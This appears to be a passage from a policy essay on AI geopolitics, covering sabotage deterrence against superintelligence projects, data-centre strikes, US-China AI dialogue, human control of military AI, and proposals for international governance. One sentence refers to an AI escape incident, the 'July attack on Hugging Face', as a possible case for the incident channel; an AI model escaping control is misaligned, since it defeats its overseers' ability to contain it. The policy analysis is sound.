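Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state, because a state that stops its project loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100 and loses 10 if its attempt fails. Even if sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, the expected gain from racing is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. Stopping gains the state nothing, so it does better by racing.

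Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful. The state would have to spend money on protecting its project, which would slow it down. If the state refused to negotiate, it would reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then justify harsher measures. But Hendrycks and Khoja thereby concede much of the objection, because against an adversary this determined their plan escalates towards bombing.

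*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Israel and the United States bombed a country without nuclear weapons, whereas an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, would be an attack on a nuclear power.

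Bombing a data centre might not achieve its purpose. Large data centres are hard to hide and slow to replace, as Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise, so destroying one could delay a training run by months. But a trained model fits on a few disks, so, like Iran's uranium, it could survive the destruction of the facility that produced it.

Michael Mazarr and Karl Mueller, two of the RAND researchers who criticised the sabotage plan, would prefer to make a rival's lead less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A state that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first. This approach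 depends on states being able to survive a rival's lead, which Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt.

### Where diplomacy stands

Diplomacy is far behind these proposals. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The two governments might well disagree about whether an escape like the July attack on Hugging Face would count.

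War on the Rocks (2026), a website on defence and strategy, stressed that these arrangements have no verification or enforcement and do not limit what either country can build. It compared them to Cold War confidence-building measures. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and used it to avoid misunderstandings during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. States can abandon such measures as easily as they adopt them. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement of this type.

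Trump and Xi met again in China in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but the American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024 the two countries had made a narrower commitment, to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

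The new understanding would be very hard to verify even if they wrote it down. A weapon looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chooses its targets, and a software update could change which of them does so overnight. The word "involved" is also vague. If a system proposes 80 targets an hour, an officer who approves every one has an average of 45 seconds for each but could still count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

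The understanding may still have some value. Neither government wants software to start a war, so each has its own reason to comply, and officers who favour caution can now cite their leader's promise. But because both governments already had that reason, the understanding may do little to change either army's plans.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that no broader consensus on military AI is possible until the United States and China agree. For AI in general, they oppose a single global regulator and prefer many overlapping groups, which can adapt faster and do not all fail at once. That seems sensible for technical standards and research, but it would do less to restrain a state that wanted to cheat, since the state could choose the least demanding groups.

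Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the campaigners who wrote to European leaders in November endorsed it, according to Uuk. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments set up after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for dangers in the banking system. That board cannot compel its members to follow its recommendations. A similar body for AI could compare incidents across countries and warn governments early, but it would need their consent to do anything more.

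The European Union is renewing its push for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU hopes Trump's losses in the midterm elections will make a deal more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opening to work with Congress but expects it to take time.

The US Constitution makes that route difficult. The president negotiates treaties, and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them, so a Democratic majority cannot commit the country to a treaty against Trump's wishes. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

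Europe could start with willing countries and offer members benefits such as easier access to its market for models that pass a shared safety test. Other states might then join to avoid losing trade. The Montreal Protocol grew in much the same way, but the United States, then the largest producer of CFCs, was one of its main advocates from the start.
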